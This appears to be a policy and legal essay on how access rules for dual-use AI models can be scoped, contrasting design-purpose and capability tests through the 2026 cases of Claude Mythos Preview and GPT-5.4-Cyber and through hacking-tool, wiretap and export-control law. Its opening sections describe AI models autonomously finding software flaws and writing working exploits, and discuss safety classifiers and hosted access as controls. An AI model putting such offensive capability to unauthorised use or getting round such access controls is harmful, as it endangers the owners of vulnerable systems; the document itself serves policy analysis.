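# Design-purpose and capability tests for restricting access to dual-use AI models

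## What an access rule for a dual-use AI model has to decide

A dual-use AI model can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. In computer security, those ends are defending systems and breaking into them, and by 2026 the strongest AI models had become good at both. Governments and AI developers have responded with access rules, which are laws, licence conditions or company policies that limit who may obtain or use a model. Any such rule needs a test for which models it covers. The test can depend on what the maker designed the model for, as it often does in export-control lists for other goods, or on what the model can do.

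Two models from April 2026 show how different the answers can be. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, meaning one trained for a wide range of tasks rather than a single field. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and the company did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that Anthropic's testers were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and chain those together.

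A week later its competitor OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-5.4 tuned for security work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a model that refuses fewer security questions and can take compiled programs apart without their source code. At first, OpenAI offered the model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

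Suppose a law restricts "AI systems designed for cyberattack". Read literally, it covers neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.4-Cyber. Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general model, and its hacking skill was a by-product of better coding and reasoning. OpenAI built GPT-5.4-Cyber for defensive security work. Changing the phrase to "systems designed for finding vulnerabilities" would probably cover GPT-5.4-Cyber but still miss Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too dangerous for general release. A regulator could decline to rely on OpenAI's stated purpose, but the law still wouldn't cover Mythos Preview, since Anthropic, by its own account, made no comparable design choice.

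A rule on "models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities without human help" would cover Mythos Preview, based on Anthropic's own evidence. Whether it would cover GPT-5.4-Cyber is less clear. OpenAI had rated the underlying GPT-5.4 as "high" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous abilities, but a legislator could set the threshold above or below that level.

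### Why attackers and defenders do much of the same work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen variants of the definition, most of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit or trigger. An exploit is the code or method that uses the weakness.

Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds in memory, but the team thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and then wrote an exploit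 that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a server running the system's file-sharing service.

Defenders also need exploits, so rule-makers can't assume that only attackers write them. In the FreeBSD case, the researchers say they might have concluded from the source code alone that a standard protection made the flaw harmless. It took an attempted attack by the model to show them that the protection did not apply. Defenders who have thousands of reported flaws and too few people to fix them need this kind of evidence to decide what to fix first.

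The overlap is greater in penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines it as using "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might".

A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability, but it can also help attackers. Anyone who studies it can work out where the flaw was and more easily write an attack on systems that don't yet have the patch. Carlini and colleagues tested this with a list of 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers. Mythos Preview selected 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits in more than half of its attempts.

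Defensive and offensive work differ only after the flaw is found. The defender reports it to whoever maintains the software and waits for a patch, while the attacker uses it on a system without permission. Whether users have permission and what they do next are not properties of the model, and often can't be determined from what they type. Carlini and colleagues began their searches with an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," which a criminal could also send.

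Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of random inputs until something crashes, are a precedent for dual-use AI models. When they first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues recall that they did, but fuzzers have since become a standard part of how defenders secure open-source software. The team expects language models to follow the same path eventually, but concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. This forecast comes from the company that makes the model. Still, a strict rule on fuzzers in their early years would have kept them from the people who now depend on them.

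### Where someone can cut off access

Training produces a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and train it further. A developer or government can therefore limit access at three points.

Control over the weights comes first, because it includes protecting them from theft and deciding whether anyone else gets a copy. Most leading developers keep the weights and offer hosted access, in which customers send requests to the model over the internet. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4-Cyber were both offered this way. A host can check who holds an account, block individual requests and quickly switch the service off. When a US government directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, the company suspended both for all users within a day, according to Chatham House's *The US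 government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The remaining place to restrict access is the decision to publish. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can withhold the weights before publication, but afterwards nobody can recall the copies, and users can run the model without anyone checking their identity or refusing their requests.

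An access rule does not keep an ability scarce for long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models as powerful as Mythos Preview within six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. If he is right, a restriction gives defenders some time to patch.

Governments already limit access to dual-use goods mainly through export licences, which are official permissions to send a controlled item to a foreign place or person. Kolja Brockmann's backgrounder for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains how this system applies to AI. Governments keep lists of controlled items, usually with technical specifications, and exporters need a licence for anything on them. Many states also control unlisted items when the buyer intends to use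 them for purposes such as nuclear weapons. Software already in the public domain is generally exempt, which matters a good deal for open-weight models.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defines "export" to include electronic transmission out of the country. The definition also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Sending model weights abroad fits this definition fairly easily. It is harder to fit the case of a foreigner querying a model that stays in an American data centre, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the result as a "regulatory gray zone".

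### Four kinds of test

The tests that rule-makers can use differ in what the decision-maker has to look at.

- A *design-purpose test* covers an item because of what its maker designed, adapted or marketed it to do. Export lists often use the phrase "specially designed" for this. The evidence is the maker's choices, such as training data, added features and sales material.
- A *capability test* covers an item because of what it can do, whatever the maker intended. The evidence is performance. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for instance, gave Mythos Preview hacking challenges and simulated networks to attack.
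- A *user test* turns on who wants access. The evidence might be a verified identity, an employer or a nationality.
- A *request test* turns on what a user asks for on one occasion. The usual instrument is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful.

Design-purpose and capability tests classify models, while user and request tests classify people and requests without settling whether the model itself is dangerous. Ball (2025) and a co-author, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, treat a similar, older debate over whether to regulate AI models or their uses as central to policy on the most advanced AI. OpenAI leans towards focusing on users, arguing that because cyber capabilities are dual-use, "risk isn't defined by the model alone". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the release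 of GPT-5.4-Cyber as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who can use them.

In practice, rule-makers combine the tests. Anthropic used a capability test when it restricted Mythos Preview because of its measured ability, and a user test when it chose which organisations would get it. Export law pairs lists of items with checks on the buyer and the intended use. But user and request tests need someone to control access between the user and the model, and no one can do that once the weights are published. For an open-weight model, the only effective test is therefore one applied to the model itself before publication.

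### How a test can fail

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why rules for new technologies fail to serve their purpose, borrows two terms from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is overinclusive if it covers things that a perfectly drafted rule would not, and underinclusive if it misses things that a perfectly drafted rule would cover. The article's example is a ban on vehicles in a park. If the ban is meant to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because many vehicles don't run on diesel. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand.

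A rule for dual-use AI models is overinclusive if it covers harmless or defensive models, such as one that can explain old, patched flaws to students but can't find new ones. It is underinclusive if it misses dangerous ones. Within a single test, reducing one error usually increases the other. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that when a rule covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, a low threshold risks covering too much and a high one too little. But a badly chosen test can make both errors at once. The rule on systems "designed for finding vulnerabilities" covered the defenders' model and missed the more alarming one, and adjusting a threshold would not have fixed that.

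Mythos Preview poses a further difficulty because it is both a defensive tool and a dangerous one. A yes-or-no rule for the whole model would either deny it to the people who maintain critical software, who need it, or make it available to attackers as well. This is the best argument for adding a test of the user or the request wherever hosting makes one possible.

The two errors also harm different people. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, warns that restrictions cannot fully keep similar abilities from adversaries, who may use open models just behind the leading ones, steal a restricted model or build their own. If defenders meanwhile go without, organisations grow steadily more exposed, which the report calls an "offensive overhang". The opposite error, allowing too much access, is worst for open-weight models, because a government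 can do very little about it after publication.

Accuracy isn't enough to make a test usable. Three practical demands come on top, and rule-makers have to weigh them against it.

The regulator or developer should be able to apply the test before release. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that people generally can't measure a model's capabilities until training is over, but can estimate the computation needed before training starts. A capability test therefore comes too late to govern whether a company trains a model, but it can still govern release if the company waits for the results.

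Developers should also be able to predict the test's result. If a definition is vague, some companies will restrict more than the law requires and others will unintentionally break the law. The same article cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, which covered models with "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious security risk, including automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Nobody can determine objectively, and with much certainty, whether a model meets that description.

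Finally, the test should be hard to evade. A design-purpose test is easy to evade if the regulator relies on the maker's own account of the model's purpose, because the maker can change the account without changing the model. Capability tests also have gaps, since a model may pass in one form and reach users in another. The executive order anticipated this by including models that someone could easily modify to reach the dangerous level and models whose makers had added safeguards to block the dangerous uses.

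These demands often conflict with accuracy. In Schauer's example, a speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, yet drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than an instruction to "drive safely". Heim and Koessler find the same conflict in AI rules. They accept that measured capabilities indicate risk better than the amount of training computation does, but they recommend computation as the initial filter because regulators can measure it early and cheaply.

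## How laws test what a tool was designed for

A workable design-purpose test needs evidence beyond the maker's own account. Lawmakers have drawn on the maker's intent, the item's technical features, the seller's marketing and how people actually use the item. The mix varies a lot, even between laws with nearly the same wording. Criminal laws on hacking tools rely most on intent. US export rules use the phrase "specially designed", but they start with the item's properties and consider the maker's intentions mostly as grounds for excluding an item.

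### Hacking tools in the Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, opened for signature in November 2001. It covers both break-ins and the trade in tools for them. Article 6 applies to making, selling or distributing a device or program "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as unauthorised access, interception or sabotage.

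The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty says the drafters argued at length over which devices the offence should cover. They thought covering only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime was too narrow, because prosecutors would face "insurmountable difficulties of proof" and could rarely use the offence. They also rejected covering every device, including lawfully made ones, because then only the defendant's state of mind would separate a crime from ordinary business. As a compromise, they covered devices "objectively designed, or adapted, primarily" for an offence, and expected this wording to exclude most dual-use devices without any further exception.

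The drafters added two further protections anyway. The defendant must directly intend that somebody will use the device for one of the offences. The article also exempts tools for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. The Council of Europe's examples are the "cracking-devices" and network analysis devices that industry designs to check its own products.

The word "objectively" is difficult to apply because a purpose is something a person has, and a court can only infer it from things that other people can see. The drafters didn't say which things count, so national courts have to decide.

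### The German ruling on section 202c

Germany put Article 6 into its criminal code in August 2007 as section 202c. As first enacted, the section set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing data theft or interception by making, obtaining or passing on a computer program whose purpose was to commit such a crime. The German text leaves out the Convention's word "primarily", and the government wrote in its explanation of the bill that it was enough for crime to be one of a program's purposes. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, worried that this would catch people who used hacking tools in good faith. The Bundestag's legal committee replied that courts should read the section in line with the Convention, so that it covered only programs made primarily for crime.

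Three people complained to the constitutional court. One managed a security firm that carried out penetration tests, partly with programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security tools, including the popular network scanner nmap, and put them on his website for anyone to download. He knew that a few students had misused the tools. The third was a Linux user who feared that just installing nmap had become a crime.

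In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) declined to take up the complaints. It held that none of the three complainants faced a real risk of prosecution. To explain why, it had to decide what a program's "purpose" is.

The judges first consulted two dictionaries and an encyclopedia, which all define a purpose as something a person is trying to achieve. A program can be suitable for a crime, even especially suitable, without anyone having had that aim. They then compared other offences, such as counterfeiting money, where the test is whether equipment is suitable for forgery. Legal commentators read even that test narrowly, so it excludes a powerful colour copier because the copier has other uses. The legislature chose a different word in section 202c, so it presumably meant something narrower still. The government had also told the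 Bundesrat during the debate that the law would not cover dual-use tools. Germany's constitution forbids courts to punish anything beyond the wording of a criminal statute, so the judges concluded that treating suitability as purpose would be unconstitutional as well as wrong.

The court read the law to require that a developer wrote or modified the program with the intention of using it for these crimes, and that there be outward signs of that intention. These signs could be in the form of the program, or in the maker's sales policy and advertising if these are clearly aimed at illegal use. The judges left the details to the criminal courts.

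By this reasoning, the law did not cover nmap. The professor had shown only that people could use his tools for crime, and his students' misuse was not evidence of what the developers had intended. The judges also took the name "security analysis tools" as a sign of a legitimate purpose. That seems generous, since developers can easily choose a name that sounds legitimate.

The security manager's case was harder, because he admitted to using real malware. The court accepted that criminals had probably written those programs for criminal ends, judging by where the programs came from and how they circulated. But section 202c also requires that the defendant be preparing a crime, and a penetration test ordered by the system's owner is not one. A tester may therefore obtain malware even from a forum whose other visitors probably have bad intentions. If the law had considered only the developer's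 purpose, and not the user's, the security manager's work would have been illegal.

Some people in the field thought this approach was misguided. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that a program's purpose always depends on the situation in which it is used. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the country's society of computer scientists, argued that programs typically have no single purpose that computer science could define. The judges partly avoided this problem by looking for the developer's purpose instead of the code's. In a draft text from the Bundestag (2013), members of its commission on the internet still wanted to study how the reformed hacking laws affected the search for security flaws, partly because security companies and universities remained uncertain after the ruling.

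### "Primarily designed" and "primarily useful"

Two US statutes depend less on what the maker had in mind. Section 1201 of the copyright code bans trade in technology that defeats the digital locks on copyrighted works. Its text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, gives three alternative grounds, any of which is enough:

- the technology "is primarily designed or produced" for getting around the lock;
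- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
- the seller markets it, or knowingly works with someone who markets it, for that use.

A maker with innocent intentions can therefore still break the law if the product has hardly any other commercial use, and the seller of an ordinary tool can break it by how they advertise the tool. These rules cover some cases that a test of intent would miss. Courts still have to decide what "primarily designed" means. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York considered DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The defendants pointed to people who wanted to play their DVDs on Linux computers, but the court found that DeCSS was designed primarily to circumvent the scrambling.

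Section 1201 has an exception for security testing that depends on both the tool's purpose and the tester's behaviour. People may break a digital lock to test or fix a computer's security if the owner or operator has authorised them, and they may make and distribute tools for the sole purpose of such tests. Whether the exception applies depends partly on what testers do with their findings, such as whether they share them with the system's developer or handle them in a way that helps others break the law.

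The wiretap law relies less on intent. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code, as published on the government's GovInfo site, makes it a crime to make, own or sell a device whose design "renders it primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The defendant's motive for building the device matters little, because the defendant need only know, or have reason to know, what the design makes it useful for.

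The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual* gives examples from the law's legislative history. The ban covers a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and microphones disguised as a wristwatch, a tie clip or a stapler. It does not cover the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although these can also pick up a distant private conversation and may well capture sound better than the banned devices. Congress based the distinction on disguise, which an inspector can see, and on what people ordinarily use the equipment for. It also banned advertising a device for secret listening, even if the device isn't primarily useful for it.

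Software rarely reveals its purpose as clearly as a microphone disguised as a martini olive does. A scanning program made for intruders might be identical to one made for administrators, and then a judge can consider only how it was advertised and who the customers were.

### "Specially designed" in US export rules

Export lists use "specially designed" to exempt items as well as to include them. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), for example, exempts handguns specially designed for slaughtering domestic animals. Its schedule of military goods, which contains this exemption, defines dozens of terms but not "specially designed". The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states on common control lists, doesn't define the phrase either, although it uses it in many entries, including those on intrusion software. Governments interpret the phrase for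 themselves, and SIPRI finds that their different readings make controls on software stricter in some countries than in others.

The United States has a long definition of "specially designed" in section 772.1 of the export regulations published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The definition took effect in October 2013 and applies only when an entry on the control list contains the phrase. Lawyers call its structure "catch and release" because a broad first step catches items and a set of exceptions then releases some of them.

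The main catch covers any item that, "as a result of development", has properties "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding" what a control-list entry describes. BIS explains this with a garage-door opener. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a coded signal that makes another device do something, so somebody could use it to detonate a bomb, but it isn't specially designed for that because its range is short and its coding is simpler than detonation equipment usually requires. The catch would cover a device with a longer range, better protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps.

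This comparison does not depend on the maker's intent. An inspector would look at range, coding and signal type, and a manufacturer's claim that a long-range, blasting-cap-specific transmitter was meant for garages would not change the result. So the first step is partly a capability test, even though it is called a design-purpose test. The words "as a result of development" require that the properties came from development work, but not that anyone intended the controlled use. The British list uses almost the same wording, "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding", to define which technology is "required" for a controlled item, and that wording has little to do with purpose.

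The definition is only partly a capability test, though, because the garage-door opener could set off a bomb but is not controlled. An item's properties must have what BIS calls a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the listed performance, one that is "central or special". If a product produces a dangerous result through features it shares with many harmless products, an exporter has a decent argument that the definition doesn't cover it.

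BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) confirm that this step is the entire test for finished products. Parts, components, accessories and software are also subject to a much wider catch, which covers anything "for use in or with" an item described on the control lists. That catch alone would include the screws in a fighter jet, so the releases apply to these items.

Some releases do not depend on what a part's developer intended. Screws, washers, springs, wire and solder are always released, and a government ruling can release a particular part. Another release covers parts already used in products that are uncontrolled or face only the lightest controls. A pump from a lightly controlled aircraft stays released if the manufacturer reshapes it to fit a military aircraft, but loses the release if stronger materials let it work at higher pressure. Under the BIS guidance, a part's original design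 history does not matter for this release, so a component first developed for a weapon can be released once it is in production for pickup trucks.

The remaining releases do depend on what the developer knew or intended. The one for general-purpose development frees a part or program if its developer had no knowledge that it was for a particular product, such as a certain fighter jet, or for a type of product, such as aircraft. Others free items developed for both controlled and ordinary products, or only for ordinary ones. Exporters have to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without such documents, the item is not released, whatever the developer knew or intended. With them, later events such as the item's first use or who its largest group of buyers is don't count against the exporter.

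The US definition accepts all four kinds of evidence, but at different stages. An item's properties bring it under the definition, proof of intent or ordinary use can exclude it, and marketing counts only as evidence of what the developer planned. The State Department's rules for military goods, in eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, begin with nearly the same test for including items.

### The EU's cyber-surveillance items

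The EU's 2021 export regulation, Regulation 2021/821, defines "cyber-surveillance items" as dual-use products specially designed for the "covert surveillance of natural persons" by taking or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Some of these are on the EU's control list and need an export licence. Under Article 5, a "catch-all" provision, an exporter also needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have warned that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters who learn of such plans themselves must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

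The European Commission issued guidance on the wording in October 2024, in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024). The text that ministers approved, the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), first describes an item as designed for covert surveillance when its technical features are suitable for it and objectively enable it. "Therefore", it continues, covert surveillance must have been the "main purpose" of the product's development and design. That doesn't follow, because a product can be very suitable for spying on people without having been built mainly for that. The sensible reading is probably that an item must meet both conditions, but the guidelines don't state this explicitly.

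A 2023 draft would have counted items that were "at least suitable" for covert surveillance. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a technology trade association, objected that this lowered the threshold and broke with established practice in some member states. The final text includes the stricter "main purpose" wording, though it doesn't require that spying be the only possible use. It also confirms that products for purely commercial uses such as billing, marketing or network security fall outside the definition.

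Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI are less sure that the definition excludes security products. They describe vulnerability scanners as "dual-intent" tools. Companies build these to help organisations test their own security, but attackers can use them too, and Bromley and Maletta think the definition could cover some of them. An ordinary scanner seems unlikely to meet the "main purpose" condition. But they report that businesses asked for worked examples and case studies and got none, so the question remains open.

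The Article 5 test covers both an item's design and the buyer's intended use. Under the guidelines, an exporter counts as "aware" of planned misuse only if it has positive knowledge of it, and a theoretical risk isn't enough. But exporters must investigate their customers and can't use not having asked as an excuse. Governments had made little use of the catch-all by late 2024, and Bromley and Maletta suspect that one reason was exporters' confusion about how to apply it.

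### One network scanner under three wordings

A network scanner such as nmap sends small probes to many computers and records which ones answer and what services they run. Administrators use it to find forgotten servers, and intruders use it to choose a target.

An ordinary network scanner falls outside the offence in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention because its developer did not design it primarily for crime. The Convention's drafters named network analysis devices as legitimate. German judges reached the same result for the scanner nmap when they applied Germany's version of the offence.

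The US export definition can only be applied to a list entry. If an entry covered "software specially designed for gaining unauthorised access to computers", a scanner would fall outside it, because it finds open services but doesn't break into them. Like the garage-door opener, it lacks the properties needed for the controlled function. If the entry instead covered software specially designed for mapping other people's networks, the scanner would be caught whatever its developer intended, because its properties are exactly what achieve that function. The developer would then need a release. The one for general-purpose software is little help, because it requires that the developer had no particular type of product in mind, and a scanner is written for networked computers. The release for software already in use with ordinary products seems more likely to apply, provided that the scanner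 does the same job as one that people already run with uncontrolled office machines.

The EU definition probably does not cover a scanner, even though a scanner collects data from information systems and the people whose machines it probes seldom notice. The definition concerns the surveillance of natural persons, which according to the Council of the European Union does not include watching "objects, sites or machines as such". The exclusion for network security also suggests that a scanner is not covered. That could change if a company built the scanner into a larger system for tracking people, since a system can qualify even when one of its components does not.

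If the developer instead writes the same scanner for burglars and advertises it on a criminal forum as a quick way to find victims, the program could fall under section 202c in Germany, because the advertising shows the maker's intention. The American catch gives the same result as before, since the scanner's properties haven't changed, but a marketing plan from the development phase that openly stated this purpose would weaken the case for a release. The EU definition still doesn't apply to a tool that examines machines. Two identical programs can therefore be treated differently under German law and alike under EU law. The German result is right if the aim is to punish people who help burglars, but it makes little sense if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from spreading, because the code is equally useful to a burglar whoever wrote it and however they sold it.

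### The case for and against testing purpose

The main argument for design-purpose tests is that they don't restrict ordinary tools. People can commit crimes with colour copiers, sports microphones and network scanners, so a rule based on what tools can do would need a long list of exemptions to let people keep using them. Bromley and Maletta note that, as of 2024, the cyber-surveillance tools on the EU's control list were all "single-use" products for police and intelligence agencies, because states feared disrupting trade in legitimate security tools.

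These tests also suit criminal law, which normally punishes people only when they are at fault. Because the German court insisted on the developer's intention, the law can punish someone who writes a password stealer for thieves without punishing a developer when a stranger misuses their scanner for administrators. Developers can also follow the rule from the start of a project, because they know what they mean to build before there is a finished product to measure.

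Critics most often object that intent is easy to disguise. A seller of criminal software can call it an auditing tool, post a warning against illegal use and say nothing about the customers. Legislators and courts have therefore looked for evidence that is harder to fake. The US rule on contemporaneous documents stops exporters from inventing an innocent history afterwards, but it can't stop a company from writing suitable papers in advance. Section 1201's test of other commercial uses is harder to cheat because it depends on whether the product has a real market apart from breaking digital locks. For a new product, though, evidence of that market may not exist until the product is already in circulation.

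Purposes also change, and the laws handle this unevenly. The American release for parts in ordinary production can free a component from controls despite its military origins. The laws provide much less for a tool whose users change from testers to criminals. "Adapted" in the Convention and "modified" in the German ruling apply when somebody alters a program for crime, but not when only its users change. In Germany, the developer's original intention would still protect a harmless-looking program even if most of its buyers turned out to be criminals. Sometimes the original intention is unknown. The BIS guidance discusses a twenty-year-old component whose current maker has no record of its development, so the exporter has to rely on how people use it today.

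Some software has a fairly clear purpose, such as malware that its author sells only to thieves, and courts routinely infer purposes from objects and advertisements. The German computer scientists' objection that software has no definable purpose is therefore too strong. The objection is more persuasive for products that do many things, which may have no identifiable "main purpose", and general-purpose AI models are an extreme case.

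Even with better evidence, a design-purpose test can't catch a dangerous tool like Mythos Preview, because its maker had no guilty purpose. The Chaos Computer Club saw the opposite problem with section 202c, which it thought made people trying to improve security nervous while criminals could still get their programs from foreign websites.

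## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

In December 2013 the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement put tools for breaking into computers on their common control lists. The new entries used the phrase "specially designed", which the states had never defined. In 2015 the United States proposed rules to apply the entries, but it dropped them after security researchers objected, renegotiated the wording and adopted the result in 2021. The main dispute was whether a phrase about design could distinguish a spyware company's products from the tools defenders use.

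### Spyware sales and the two proposals

The new entries were a response to a growing trade in surveillance tools. Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner (2014) cite a Wall Street Journal estimate that the retail market grew from nearly nothing in 2001 to around $5 billion a year in 2011. Government documents that became public when regimes fell in the Arab uprisings revealed some of the trade. Companies had exported surveillance technology to Assad's Syria and Gaddafi's Libya, and several companies in the United States, France and Britain later faced legal challenges.

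Another seller was Gamma International, based in Britain and Germany, which made the FinFisher spyware available to buyers. The Ethiopian government used Gamma's technology against a citizen in Maryland, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2016). Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, discovered this before the US government did. Export rules at the time did not cover some of these products. The British and French governments, which critics had singled out for allowing such exports, each proposed a new entry for the Wassenaar control list, and the full membership adopted both.

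The French entry covers systems that monitor whole networks, but only if they meet every item on a long list, such as working on a national-grade internet backbone and mapping the relationships between people. The British entry, which caused almost all the later trouble, was aimed at "offensive cyber tools" that break into individual devices. A week after the decision, the campaign group Privacy International cautiously welcomed both entries in *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. It thought the French entry was so narrow that it might miss some of the worst systems, and the British one so broad that it could catch more products than intended.

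### What the 2013 text controls

The British entry depends on a new term, "intrusion software". Software has to meet two conditions to fall under the definition.

The first is that someone "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective countermeasures. Monitoring tools include antivirus products and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for ensuring that code runs safely. For example, address space layout randomisation (ASLR) shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory so that an attacker can't easily find them, and sandboxing limits what a program can reach.

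The second condition is that the software either takes or changes data, or modifies a program's "standard execution path" so that it runs "externally provided instructions". The latter means that the program leaves its normal course and follows an outsider's commands.

The definition describes commercial spyware quite well. Privacy International quotes FinFisher's boast that it could bypass 40 regularly tested antivirus systems, and brochures from its Italian competitor Hacking Team made similar claims. The definition excludes debuggers, which developers use to find errors in programs, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine. It also excludes reverse-engineering tools, software that protects copyrighted works, and software that owners install to track or recover their devices.

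Intrusion software itself does not need a licence. The entries instead cover the things around it:

- systems, equipment and components specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (entry 4.A.5);
- software specially designed or modified to do the same (4.D.4);
- "technology", meaning technical know-how, for developing intrusion software (4.E.1.c).

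Other entries extend the controls to software and know-how for making the controlled tools. If a company sells spyware to a foreign police force, it needs a licence for the tool that plants the program on a dissident's phone and for the console that officers use to run it, but not for the program itself.

The drafters apparently chose this arrangement to protect researchers, who regularly send each other malware samples. Officials involved in the drafting said they had never meant the controls to cover legitimate research tools, according to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*.

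The words "specially designed" in the definition require only a technical purpose, which is to get past protections. The definition doesn't mention spying or whether the device's owner has agreed. A penetration tester's exploit has the same technical purpose, so a tool the tester builds to produce such exploits is "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, and the design-purpose phrase in the entries can't exclude it.

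### The building blocks of security research

The most detailed criticism came from four computer scientists in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, October 2014). They supported the aim of protecting dissidents from surveillance, but argued that the definition described elementary techniques that programmers use all the time and treated one possible use of those techniques as the only one.

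One of their examples is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a program's calls to Windows and redirects them to other code. Developers use it to repair, monitor and debug software, and malware authors use it too. Another is BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, which installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. A third is hot-patching, in which engineers repair a program while it runs. The patching software has to scan memory for addresses that ASLR has shuffled, so in a sense it defeats a protective countermeasure.

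These examples vary in strength. Bratus and colleagues call the change of execution path the "centerpiece" of the definition, but software must also be specially designed to evade monitoring or defeat protections. Neither Detours nor the browser add-ons they mention obviously meets that condition. Hot-patching comes closer, although a regulator could reply that it finds the shuffled addresses only in order to repair software. Without an agreed definition of "specially designed", developers couldn't be sure that a regulator would take this view.

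Automatic exploit generation is the best example of a defensive tool that the controls cover even when every word is read strictly. These tools search a program for flaws and write working exploits for them, so that developers know what to fix first. The controls apply because an exploit often has to get past protections to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and researchers design the tools to produce such exploits.

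Bratus and colleagues also thought that exempting intrusion software itself gave researchers much less protection than the drafters expected. Besides samples, researchers need to exchange explanations, methods and tools that automate the work, all of which the entries control. As software develops, functions also tend to move from individual programs into shared libraries and development tools. A technique that needs no licence when a researcher writes it by hand could need one once someone automates it. The list of exclusions doesn't solve this because it names finished products. A debugger is exempt, but if someone separately distributes the component that lets it interrupt other programs, a court might decide that the component is not a debugger.

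Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which they defined mainly as software designed to send out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Spyware has to send data back to its operators, but an exploit that only demonstrates a flaw does not, so this definition would have separated FinFisher from most research tools much better than the adopted text did. It would also have left out tools that break in to sabotage a system without taking anything, and companies that sell exploits for others to build into spyware. Bratus and colleagues understood the aim as only protecting dissidents from surveillance, and for that purpose these omissions matter less than they would to a government that is also worried about its own security.

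### The US proposal of May 2015

The entries have legal force in a state only once that state adopts them. BIS, the US regulator, proposed to do so on 20 May 2015 in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The proposal would have required a licence to send the listed items anywhere except Canada. BIS said that the entries included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find vulnerabilities, and that the know-how entry included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers", much as Bratus and colleagues had feared.

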